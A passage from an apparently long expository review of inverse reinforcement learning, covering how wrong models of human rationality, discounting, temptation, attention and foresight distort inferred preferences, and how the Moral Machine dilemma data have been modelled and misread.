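By the new measure, no model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with rewards is safe against small errors about behaviour. If someone picks A over B 50.1% of the time and the observer estimates 49.9%, the observer infers the opposite preference. This mistake matters little if the person barely cares which option they get, but someone who strongly prefers A may also choose almost evenly if they choose carelessly, and the Boltzmann formula cannot distinguish the two cases.

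Errors about how people discount the future can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward function about as far from the truth as an unrelated one. In 2023, they had presumed that a nearly right discount factor would give a nearly right ranking, but left the question for later work.

As with people who discount unevenly, a small error can cause trouble because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. The person would treat a detour with a reward of 900 now and −1,000 at the next step the same as a detour with no reward at either step. With a factor of 0.91, the first detour is worth −10 and the second is still worth 0. Scaling up both rewards in the first detour would widen the gap.

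The same problem arises when the observer is wrong about what the person expects their actions to do. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, the ground is slippery, and a step to the right goes straight right or along either diagonal with equal probability. A reward of 1 for every outcome averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so the person behaves the same way under both. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

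Hong and colleagues found that small errors about discounting have limited effects, while Skalse and Abate found that they can be ruinous. They can both be right because they allow for different reward functions. The two detours violate the assumption that a single reward function fits best. No such pair could arise in the grid experiments, where only the value of the goal was unknown. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may restore some guarantees, as long as the true one is not excluded. They also note that their analysis covers the worst case, so a single bad pair rules out a guarantee even if most cases go well.

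*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a guarantee for one favourable kind of error, in which the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward function close to their own. This might happen if they were slightly mistaken about the task. With enough data, the learned reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour would. The guarantee does not cover people who choose without any randomness, so it excludes anyone who strictly follows a rule.

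### Choosing the safer error

If every model of the person is wrong, designers can try to choose the less harmful one. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study people who show a robot what they want. A literal person does what is best, with some random error, while a teaching person picks actions that will inform the robot. If grass and pavement are equally good to walk on, a literal person uses either, but a teaching person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that models a literal person as teaching will therefore treat a walk on the pavement as strong evidence that the grass is forbidden, while one that models a teaching person as literal will infer too little from the same walk.

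Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly expecting teaching is never the better error when the person and the robot share the same goal. Write U for how well the pair does:

$$U(\text{teaching person, literal robot}) \ge U(\text{literal person, literal robot}) \ge U(\text{literal person, teaching robot})$$

Here a "literal robot" expects literal behaviour and a "teaching robot" expects teaching. The first inequality follows from the assumption that people who teach a literal robot do at least as well as people who ignore it. The second holds because a literal robot is, by definition, the best response to a literal person.

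They then used demonstrations from 60 people who moved around a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for themselves, and others knew that a learner would watch them and earn points for them too. The literal robot identified the reward function more accurately with both groups, although its lead with the teaching group was not statistically significant.

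One reason is that people differ. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the others. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people taught, the teaching robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The teaching robot would still have been more accurate, so real people must depart from the teaching model in other ways too. The literal person is Boltzmann-rational, so the result does not show that the Boltzmann model is safe to use for people who choose by rules of thumb.

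Giving the robot a model that predicts people better does not necessarily make its inferences more accurate. A blend of the two models predicted the teaching group far better than either did alone, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate with it. Milli and Dragan prove that better predictions can even come with worse inferences. Their example has two possible goals and three possible demonstrations. One demonstration occurs only with the first goal, another only with the second, and the third with either.

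In nine recorded cases, the better predictor assigns the demonstrations four times the probability that the other model does. Only the ambiguous demonstration leaves any doubt about the goal, but for that demonstration the poorer predictor infers the goal more accurately. It gives the nine true goals a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the better predictor. Researchers who make a model of people more realistic therefore also need to test it on people whose goals they already know.

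## Building people's limits into the inference

The Boltzmann model assumes that people's choices depart from what they want only through random error. Real errors often follow patterns, so researchers have tried to model their causes, such as false beliefs, temptation, short-sighted planning and narrow attention. Researchers cannot separate a person's values from their way of choosing by observing behaviour alone, so each of these methods also needs another source of information, and the methods differ mainly in which source they use.

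### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who discount the future hyperbolically and may be wrong about the world. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is how steeply the person discounts.

In their main example, Alice can have lunch at a vegetarian café or at either of two branches of a donut chain. She takes the shortest route to the café, but it passes one of the branches, where she stops and eats a donut. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to the other branch, which is closer to where she started. Her route is therefore poor whichever food she prefers, so a standard model can explain it only as random error.

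Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 6 to Alice and the café is worth 11. At the start, the café is six steps away and the closer donut branch is three. After discounting, the café is worth 11/7, or about 1.57, and the donut is worth 6/4, or 1.5, so she sets off for the café. Three steps later, the café is three steps away and the other donut branch is one. The café is now worth 2.75 and the donut 3, so she gives in and gets the donut.

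With these distances, Alice heads for the café only if it is worth more than 10.5 to her, and gives in only if it is worth less than 12. Evans and colleagues' program similarly infers that if Alice failed to foresee the temptation, she must like the café more than the donut, but not much more.

Another character, Beth, has similar tastes but knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut store. Alice is naive and Beth is sophisticated, in the sense used for the people who discount unevenly and consider joining a gym. Evans and colleagues write the expected value of an action as

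$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

Here U(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, d is the delay, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A naive person predicts a′ by discounting from today's point of view, with a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated person resets the delay to zero, because they will see the options that way when the time comes.

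The program looks for combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting, foresight and random error that would make the observed route likely, and several may fit. If Beth's longer route passes a closed noodle shop, she may have gone that way to avoid donuts, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues also tried the program on three trips by one person, who ate at the donut chain twice and at the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that this person prefers donuts. Their program gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. They showed the trips to 50 people, and 54% of them judged that the person prefers the café. This is weak support because the margin of error was seven percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split.

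In another experiment, 120 people saw earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café, then rated temptation as the best explanation of routes like Alice's and Beth's. In a further experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips, and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly. Temptation explains Alice's route only if her tastes fall within a narrow range, so without other evidence it is a less likely explanation.

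These comparisons show that the program makes roughly the same assumptions about people as people make about each other. They do not show that those assumptions are right, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement. The program can find only the biases its programmers included. If someone always eats at the first restaurant they see, the program has to attribute this to some mixture of tastes, discounting, false beliefs and noise.

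### A fast system and a slow one

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) starts from psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking (system 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (system 2). Peysakhovich gives each system its own reward function and discount factor.

In his example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 scores the donut 1 and the smoothie 0, while system 2 scores the donut −1 and the smoothie 1. The dieter picks the option that does best by system 2's reward function after subtracting the effort of overriding system 1:

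$$V(a) = r_2(a) - \psi\,\big(r_1(a^*) - r_1(a)\big)$$

Here a\* is the option that system 1 favours, and ψ is how hard the person finds self-control. The donut is worth −1 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the dieter chooses the smoothie if ψ is below 2. Choosing the smoothie is easier a day ahead, because system 1 discounts the future more than system 2 does. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the dieter orders the smoothie for tomorrow if ψ is below 3.3. Someone with a ψ between 2 and 3.3 therefore eats a donut today and orders the smoothie for tomorrow.

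Peysakhovich then simulated dieters with a ψ of 5 on a grid containing a donut and a smoothie. Those who started in a far corner walked around the donut to reach the smoothie, and those who started close to the donut ate it. Even with plenty of data and the correct discount factors, standard IRL inferred that the dieters liked donuts, because its model allowed no other reason for eating one. An assistant that relied on standard IRL might bring donuts to someone on a diet.

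The two-system model found that only system 1 liked donuts, provided that it made the right assumption about the dieter's foresight. In one version, the effort of self-control depends on what the dieter would do if system 1 made every later choice. In the other, it depends on what the dieter will actually do. Fitting the first version to dieters simulated with the second gave the wrong preferences, as standard IRL had. Fitting the second to dieters simulated with the first still put the preferences in the right order. Peysakhovich leaves open which version better describes real people.

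The model also needs an assumption about which system represents the person's values. Peysakhovich assumes that it is system 2, but nothing in the dieter's behaviour establishes this. The dieter might enjoy donuts, see nothing wrong with them and diet only because of pressure from others. The assumption is close to the idea of an inner rational agent, which Infante and colleagues criticised.

Another problem with applying the model to rules of thumb is that it treats a habit as a second set of wants. Peysakhovich's system 1 plans ahead to maximize its own reward, although he notes evidence that the real one relies more on past experience. Under the model, the woman who judges kidney patients by their dependents might have a system 1 that values dependents and a system 2 that also values years of life. If overriding her rule always takes too much effort, system 2 never affects her choices,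 so they contain no evidence of what it values.

### Learning the bias instead of naming it

Peysakhovich and Evans's group both had to decide in advance which biases to model. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. A program that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

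Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Because of the impossibility theorem, they had to add assumptions. They tried two sets, both of which include the assumption that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

In one case, the researchers also know what the person wants in some of the tasks. They train the network on those tasks, then keep it fixed while they search for reward functions that explain the person's behaviour in the rest. In the other case, they know none of the rewards but assume the person plans nearly optimally. They train the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjust the network and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour.

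The researchers tested both methods on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people planned perfectly. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would go as intended. Each kind also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by using the inferred reward function. It also shows how often each method predicted the moves of a simulated perfect planner after the walls had changed.

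| How the program models the person | Reward earned, average of all twelve kinds | Moves predicted for a perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learns the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learns the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learns the planner without either aid | 2.6% | 72.4% |

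Learning the planner improved on the Boltzmann assumption by about seven to ten percentage points. Without either additional assumption (the last row), the program predicted the most moves correctly, but the reward function it inferred was almost worthless.

The network's inaccuracy limited the gains. With simulated perfect planners, replacing the network with an exact planning algorithm raised the reward earned from under 90% to 98.1%. The exact algorithm also beat both learning methods for every kind of bias when the person's choices had no noise, even though it wrongly assumed near-perfect planning. For naive hyperbolic discounters, for example, it earned 96.1%, compared with 91.1% for the better learning method. But for perfect planners with Boltzmann noise added, the exact algorithm earned only 8.7%.

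A better network could reduce this loss, but it would not make the assumptions true. Shah and colleagues accept that people's biases probably differ between tasks, because people may use different rules for each one. Someone might go by dependents when choosing between patients and by price when choosing a coat. Learning how that person shops would then reveal little about how they judge patients.

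A network that starts from near-optimal planning also gets no evidence that the woman who decides by dependents alone is using a shortcut, because her choices are already optimal for someone who values only dependents.

### When a bias reveals more than perfect choice

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that an observer who knows a person's bias can sometimes learn more about that person's values than if the person planned perfectly. A choice is informative only if the person would have chosen differently with different values, and a perfect planner may make the same choice whatever they value.

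In one simulation, a driver wants to move into a lane where two slower cars are travelling. The simulation tests four levels of how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars at every level. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but overtakes by going off the road if speed matters enough. Going off the road is a mistake that shows the driver cares a lot about speed.

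Chan and colleagues measure this with mutual information, which is how much seeing the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the reward function. With four equally likely degrees, the observer starts with two bits of uncertainty. Watching the driver who plans three steps ahead removes about 1 bit, compared with about 0.8 for the one who plans five steps ahead and less than 0.01 for the one who plans seven.

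They also prove that the difference can be as large as possible. In their example, a perfect chooser reveals nothing about how much better one option is than another, while the mistakes of a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β reveal it exactly.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of bias in 20 small, randomly generated environments. Seven of the biases, at some strength, made the reward function easier to infer than it was from a perfect planner's behavior. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. At other strengths, the biases often made inference harder.

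These benefits depend on a good model of the bias. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby, and the observer concluded that it was worth at least nearly as much as a distant one the person had never considered.

The model of the bias did not have to be perfect, though. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of treating a person who looks only a fixed number of steps ahead as one who discounts the future steeply, or the reverse. These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's worst-case proof about errors in discounting, because the random environments in these tests had only 64 possible reward functions.

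Choices made by a rule of thumb may reveal much less about a person's values than choices made by weighing features against each other, even if the observer knows exactly which rule the person uses. Someone who applies take-the-best to five features reveals at most which of the 120 possible orders they use, so a complete record of their choices holds at most about 6.9 bits of information about their values. Someone who weighs the features could reveal the exchange rates between them as precisely as the observer likes, given enough varied questions. Ignoring a feature would be more informative if people decided what to ignore according to what was at stake.

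### Drivers who leave out the ice

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, published in October 2025 by a team from New York University and the Toyota Research Institute, models people who choose what to ignore. It builds on value-guided construal, a theory in cognitive science that people plan with a simplified mental picture of their situation. Someone overtaking on a highway needs to think about the car ahead and any car in the passing lane, but can ignore a car parked at the roadside.

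The team adds habits of attention to this theory. A driver from North Dakota may have learned to look out for ice, while one from southern California may tend to overlook it. Write C for the set of objects in the driver's mental picture of a scene s. The probability that the driver forms this picture is

$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)\Big)$$

Here π<sub>C</sub> is the plan that would be best if the objects in C were the only ones in the scene, and V is how well that plan works in the real scene. The second term, |C|, is the number of objects in the picture and represents the effort of attention. In the third term, φ<sub>i</sub> counts the objects of kind i in the picture and λ<sub>i</sub> is the driver's bias towards noticing them. A negative λ for ice makes the driver more likely to leave the ice out.

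Suppose a driver loses 5 points on average by leaving a patch of ice out of their mental picture. Including it takes 1 point of effort, which leaves a balance of 4 points in favor of including it. A driver with no bias notices the ice about 98% of the time. With a λ of −10 for ice, the balance becomes −6 and the driver notices it about 0.2% of the time.

The researchers tested the model on a small grid where a simulated driver earns 100 points for reaching a goal. The driver loses 1 or 2 points for each move, 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice has no penalty of its own, but a car that drives onto it has a 40% chance of slipping sideways, possibly into something else. In one scene, a driver who notices everything avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a λ of −10 for ice crosses one patch, and a driver with a λ of −100 crosses both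 and risks hitting the parked cars.

### Recovering the biases

To infer a driver's biases, the program considers every mental picture the driver might have formed. It multiplies the probability of each picture by the probability of the recorded moves given that picture, and adds up the results. It then finds the values of λ that maximize this total.

The team simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 about ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver went through each of 25 scenes five times, and the program estimated all three biases together. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well but was less accurate for those about parked cars. The researchers conclude that biases about more important objects are harder to identify, because the value of noticing such an object outweighs the bias.

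By the formula, if overlooking a parked car loses a driver 100 points, noticing it is better by 99 + λ. This is 49 for a driver with a λ of −50 and 149 for a driver with a λ of 50, so both practically always notice the car and drive the same way. More data from such scenes would not distinguish them. If overlooking a cone loses 10 points, the advantage of noticing it is 9 + λ. This is −11 for a driver with a λ of −20, who therefore misses cones that an unbiased driver would see.

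The simulated drivers' biases about parked cars are hard to detect largely because they rarely affect what the drivers do, so this difficulty may be less serious than it sounds. But the model assumes that people pay more attention when more is at stake. If a driver follows a rule such as "only watch the car in front" whatever the danger, the most harmful omissions would have the most visible effects. A very strong bias could cause crashes even under the team's model. With a λ of −110 for parked cars, the balance in the example above would be −11, and the driver would almost never notice the car.

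### What standard IRL makes of the same drivers

The researchers also fitted standard IRL to 100 trips by a driver with a λ of −10 for ice and 10 for cones. They gave it the true rewards and let it add separate bonuses for driving on any ice and on ice between cones, and adjust the discount factor and two kinds of random error. The original driver crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often. A driver simulated from the fitted model mostly crossed only one of them, moved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

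Here the wrong model of the person also predicted badly, so a researcher could have noticed the problem. A wrong model will not always predict badly. The team generated the trips with its own model, which gave that model an advantage, and allowed IRL only a few bonuses. A more flexible reward function could have fit the trips by treating the driver's inattention as a detailed set of preferences about particular patches of ice.

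Standard IRL assumes that the driver sees everything, so it takes driving on ice as evidence that the driver likes it. The attention-aware method is given a reward function that includes no liking for ice, and it attributes the same behaviour to inattention. Its success therefore shows that a program can infer a bias when it is given the person's reward function. The researchers leave inferring the bias and the reward function together to future work.

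They also showed that the method works in more realistic scenes. They simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes from a public dataset released by the self-driving car company Waymo. Each driver attended to a single other vehicle per trip, and the biases concerned that vehicle's position and motion relative to the driver's car. The program recovered the biases reliably from 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving. The other vehicles followed routes recorded in the dataset, but the drivers whose biases the program inferred were all simulated. They also kept the same mental picture throughout a trip, whereas a real driver might notice the ice halfway across.

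### Inferring values and limits together

One way to infer both is to change what a person attends to while their values stay the same. Merker and colleagues model the person teaching a robot to carry coffee this way. After the robot names a feature, they assume the person is attending to it, so they give the new demonstrations a high β for that feature and the old ones a low β. They can then estimate how much the person cares about the feature, but only if naming it did direct the person's attention.

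A program that only observes people has less information, but it can, for example, assume that they plan only a certain distance ahead. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the largest published application of IRL is a 2024 project by Barnes and colleagues, who inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. A model with a planning limit of ten steps predicted routes at least as well as one with no limit, but the limit was the same for every traveller.

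In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the limit on how far ahead people plan vary with the situation. They used data from 52 people who crossed a road in a simulator and 47 who drove on a simulated highway. Their model combines several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different horizons, from two to ten steps for pedestrians and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for drivers. Beyond its horizon, each planner relies on a learned estimate of the remaining rewards. A separate network estimates how likely the person is to be using each planner in a given situation.

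Kim and colleagues tested how often each model's most likely action matched what people did on maps and in traffic that were not in the training data.

| Model | Crossing a road | Highway driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, with no limit on planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning distance throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of distances, fixed for each trip | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of distances, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
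| Imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improved the predictions of models that learn a reward function. On the road-crossing task, most of the gain came from limiting how far ahead the model assumes people plan, and letting that distance vary with the situation added about three points more. Models that copied people's actions without inferring any values still predicted best on both tasks.

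Evidence that the model measures real foresight is weaker. More anxious pedestrians varied their planning distance less across situations, but the correlation was only −0.30 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for their scores in the game. More impulsive drivers changed their planning distance more when another car was close, but retraining the model considerably altered the estimates of this change for individual drivers.

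The inferred values hardly changed. On the highway task, the new model's reward function had a correlation of 0.86 with the one from standard IRL, within the range of 0.83 to 0.88 between training runs of the same method. On the road-crossing task, the correlation between methods was about 0.75, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 between runs of the same method. Perhaps standard IRL had already found roughly the right values, but the agreement cannot show this, because both methods could be wrong in the same way.

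The order of training also made a large change less likely. While the program learned the reward function, it gave every planning distance equal weight in every situation. It then fixed the reward function and planners before estimating which distances people were using, so what it learned about when people look further ahead could not affect its account of what they want. Kim and colleagues chose this version, and found that learning everything together predicted people's actions less well.

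## What moral dilemma surveys measure: the Moral Machine

The largest record of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016. Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and decide whom it should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) uses almost 40 million of these decisions, collected from 233 countries and territories, to report what people prefer. With that much data, chance hardly affects the averages. But each decision depends on both what the visitor values and how the visitor chooses, and a larger sample does not separate the two.

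### Thirteen forced choices

A session consists of 13 scenarios with two possible outcomes each. The scenarios use 20 characters, including a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve scenarios test six dimensions, two per dimension: humans against pets, young against old, women against men, fit against large, high against low social status, and more characters against fewer. The thirteenth is completely random. Three other features vary at random: whether the car must swerve to save a group, whether the group is in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or without a signal.

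Except in the random scenario, the site matches the two groups closely. In a gender scenario, the groups are the same size, and a female doctor in one is matched with a male doctor in the other. In a number scenario, both groups contain the same characters, but one has some extra ones. So in these scenarios, nobody has to choose between one child and two old people. A visitor can get through most of a session by spotting how the two groups differ and deciding on that basis.

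Awad and colleagues measured the average effect of each feature. This is the probability that visitors spare a group with the feature, minus the probability that they spare a group with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else that varies. Because the site assigns features at random, the calculation needs no model of how people choose. It does assume that visitors would answer a scenario in the same way wherever it came in the session. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine effects:

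| Whom visitors tended to spare | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over people crossing illegally | 0.35 |
| High status over low status | 0.35 |
| Fit over large | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever is safe if the car stays on course | 0.06 |

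Every age scenario sets a younger group against an older one, so an effect of 0.49 means that visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. This could happen if every visitor spared the young about three times in four, or if 49% of visitors always spared the young and the rest ignored age. Neither pattern shows how much anyone values a young life compared with an old one.

The effect sizes also depend on which pairs the site shows. The site later added a few scenarios with similar groups on both sides, such as young against young. Awad and colleagues left these out of their main results, and expected that giving them equal weight would halve five of the effects. When both groups are young, one of them dies, so a young group survives half the time. Averaging this 50% with the 74.5% gives 62.25%. The same calculation for the old gives 37.75%, so the effect of age falls to about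 0.245.

The effect of number would stay at 0.51, and the effect of crossing legally would rise above 0.35. Crossing legally would then rank above being young and being human. Awad and colleagues reasonably thought that including these scenarios would make the comparison between features unfair. But if the ranking depends on whether they are included, it partly reflects the questionnaire, as the exchange rate of 11 years did in the kidney survey.

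### Weights on abstract dimensions

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fitted an additive model to the same kind of data. They described each character by abstract features, such as female, old or doctor, and gave each feature a weight. The value of an outcome is the weighted sum of the features of everyone it saves. They used the Bradley-Terry model to convert the difference in value between swerving and staying on course into the probability that a visitor makes the car swerve. They call the weights "moral principles", and would explain a visitor's choice to save a female doctor instead of a man partly by the value the visitor places on doctors, as rare and useful members of society.

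Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that people in a group, such as a country, have similar weights, and their model also estimates which weights tend to go together. Someone who values infants highly, for example, probably values pregnant women highly too. They fitted the model to eight answers from each person and used it to predict the other five. Its accuracy rose steadily as the sample grew from 4 people to 128, because each person's answers helped predict everyone else's.

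Kim and colleagues also analyzed response times for 22,451 decisions by 1,727 American visitors. People took longer when the model's estimated chance of swerving was close to 50%. The researchers see this as evidence that the model captures how people resolve moral dilemmas.

However, take-the-best could produce the same pattern. Someone who checks features in order answers quickly when the top feature separates the groups, and more slowly when they must go further down the list. An additive model fitted to that person's choices gives the lower features smaller weights, so it predicts a closer call in the cases that take longer. The response times are evidence that some features matter more than others, but not that people weigh them against each other.

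### Predicting the wrong victim

In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) found a group of dilemmas in which an additive model predicts the opposite of what people chose. They used 15,226,477 decisions about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their model gives each of the 20 characters a value and adds up the values in each group. It then subtracts points if the group is crossing illegally, and more points if the car must swerve to save it. They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters on the same information, to see how much better a model could predict without these constraints.

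Agrawal and colleagues looked for the additive model's mistakes by comparing it with the neural network, whose predictions are less affected by flukes in the data. In a dataset this large, flukes account for many of the largest gaps between a model's predictions and the data. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11.3% to 25.5% chose to kill the people.

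The largest gaps came from dilemmas with a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. In one, the additive model predicted that 69.9% of participants would kill the person, and the neural network predicted 27.2%. The actual figure was 30.1%. In an earlier version of the work, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), one dilemma was between saving a cat and saving a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally. The additive model predicted that 41.1% would save the woman, but 77.9% did.

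The model goes wrong because it adds the person's penalty for crossing illegally to the penalty for making the car swerve, and the sum exceeds the difference in value between a person and an animal. In the first dilemma, the model scores the person 0.84 points below the animal, whereas the participants' choices put the person 0.84 points above it. Anyone who took the model's weights as people's values would conclude that jaywalking can make a human life worth less than a cat's.

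The same happened with age. When an old man was crossing legally and a boy illegally, the model in the earlier paper predicted that 64.7% would save the old man, but 35.0% did.

Agrawal and colleagues repaired the model by adding rules that depend on how the two groups differ. One rule gives humans extra points only if the dilemma sets them against animals, and another gives the young extra points only if the dilemma sets them against the old. Species and age are two of the six dimensions used to build the scenarios. Nobody had told participants about the dimensions, but the participants' answers followed them, so Agrawal and colleagues added rules for the other four.

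| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties | 75.6% |
| Values, penalties and a rule for each of the six dimensions | 76.0% |
| The same after three more rounds of added rules | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always giving the majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

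Correcting the model's account of humans and animals, along with the other five dimensions, raised its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The gain can be this small if the correction changes the model's predictions in few decisions. In a dilemma where 69.9% save the person, a model that predicts the opposite choice is right 30.1% of the time, so correcting it adds about 40 points. If such dilemmas made up 1% of all decisions, the correction would add 0.4 points overall.

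A researcher who judged models by overall accuracy would therefore have had little reason to look for the mistake. Steinhardt and Evans had warned that a model could predict people's choices well while attributing the wrong motives to them, and this model did so on millions of real choices. In a smaller study, comparing it with the neural network would not have revealed the mistake, because the network predicted better than the additive model only with more than 100,000 decisions.

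The new rules also made the model overestimate how often people would save a criminal instead of an animal, so Agrawal and colleagues added a separate rule for criminals. They then tested this rule in a new experiment, part of a set for which they recruited 2,086 people. Participants chose to save a criminal over a dog 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they chose to save a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man over a dog.

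### What would show that the rules are shortcuts

Agrawal and colleagues call the added rules deontological principles, which hold whatever the consequences. The data support only the weaker claim that people respond strongly to whichever dimension separates the groups. Someone who believes human lives come before animal lives would respond this way, and so would someone who looks for the difference between the groups, decides based on it and never checks the crossing signal.

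Recording where people look would not settle the matter, because someone who always puts humans first has no reason to check the signal either. A better test would change how the question looks without changing what is at stake. Suppose a woman is crossing illegally and a cat legally, and the test adds a dog to each side. Someone who puts humans before animals on principle would still save the woman. If participants began to hold the illegal crossing against her once both groups included an animal, their earlier answers would have depended on how the question looked.

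Another follow-up experiment comes close to this test. Participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. When the child's side was crossing illegally, participants saved it less often when the adults were added, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. When the child's side was crossing legally or there was no signal, seven of the eight comparisons showed no significant difference.

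Agrawal and colleagues explain this by responsibility. Children may not know that they are doing wrong, but an adult crossing with them should. The explanation is plausible and has a close parallel in criminal law, but a shortcut could produce much the same result. When the only comparison is between a child and an old person, age stands out and people choose by it. With another adult on each side, age stands out less, so more people may notice the signal. This would make them less likely to spare the child's side, mostly when that side is crossing against the signal.

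Replacing the child with a young adult would help separate the two explanations. A young adult is already responsible for crossing illegally, so under the first explanation adding a second adult should make no difference. Under the second explanation, the signal should still matter more when the groups are larger. Agrawal and colleagues did not run this version.

A third experiment suggests that some of the apparent concern for the law is really a preference for saving certain people. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading towards a woman or an athlete, participants treated that person as halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian. When it was heading towards a man or a large person, they treated that person almost as an illegal pedestrian. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants wanted to save the other person and assumed whatever would justify it.

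### An option to treat people equally

Researchers can also ask people whether they want cars to follow the rules that their choices suggest. In a 2020 study described by Paulo and colleagues, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. When participants had to choose, 96.1% said cars should save children over elderly people. When they could also say that cars should treat the two equally, 77.3% did so, and only 22.2% favoured children.

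The contrast was even sharper for gender. Fleischfresser reports in *How morally egalitarian are we?* that 87.7% favoured women when they had to choose, but 97.9% preferred equal treatment when that was an option. With β set to 1, the Bradley-Terry model would turn the 87.7% into an advantage of about 2 points for a woman's life over a man's. If nearly everyone wants the two treated equally, this number describes how people break a tie when they have to choose. The model cannot represent the values of someone who sees a tie but always breaks it in favour of women, and would assign that person an enormous preference for women.

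Fleischfresser also describes a thought experiment by Bigman and Gray in which a survey makes people choose between killing black and white pedestrians. Bigman and Gray argue that even if respondents spared one race more often overall, nobody should conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate.

*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine team's response, points out that two of Bigman and Gray's three options for age contained the word "kill", while the equal option did not. The equal option could just as accurately have been worded as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. This objection has some force, because in a second study, with 843 Americans and more neutral wording, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. For age, though, 61.1% still chose equal treatment.

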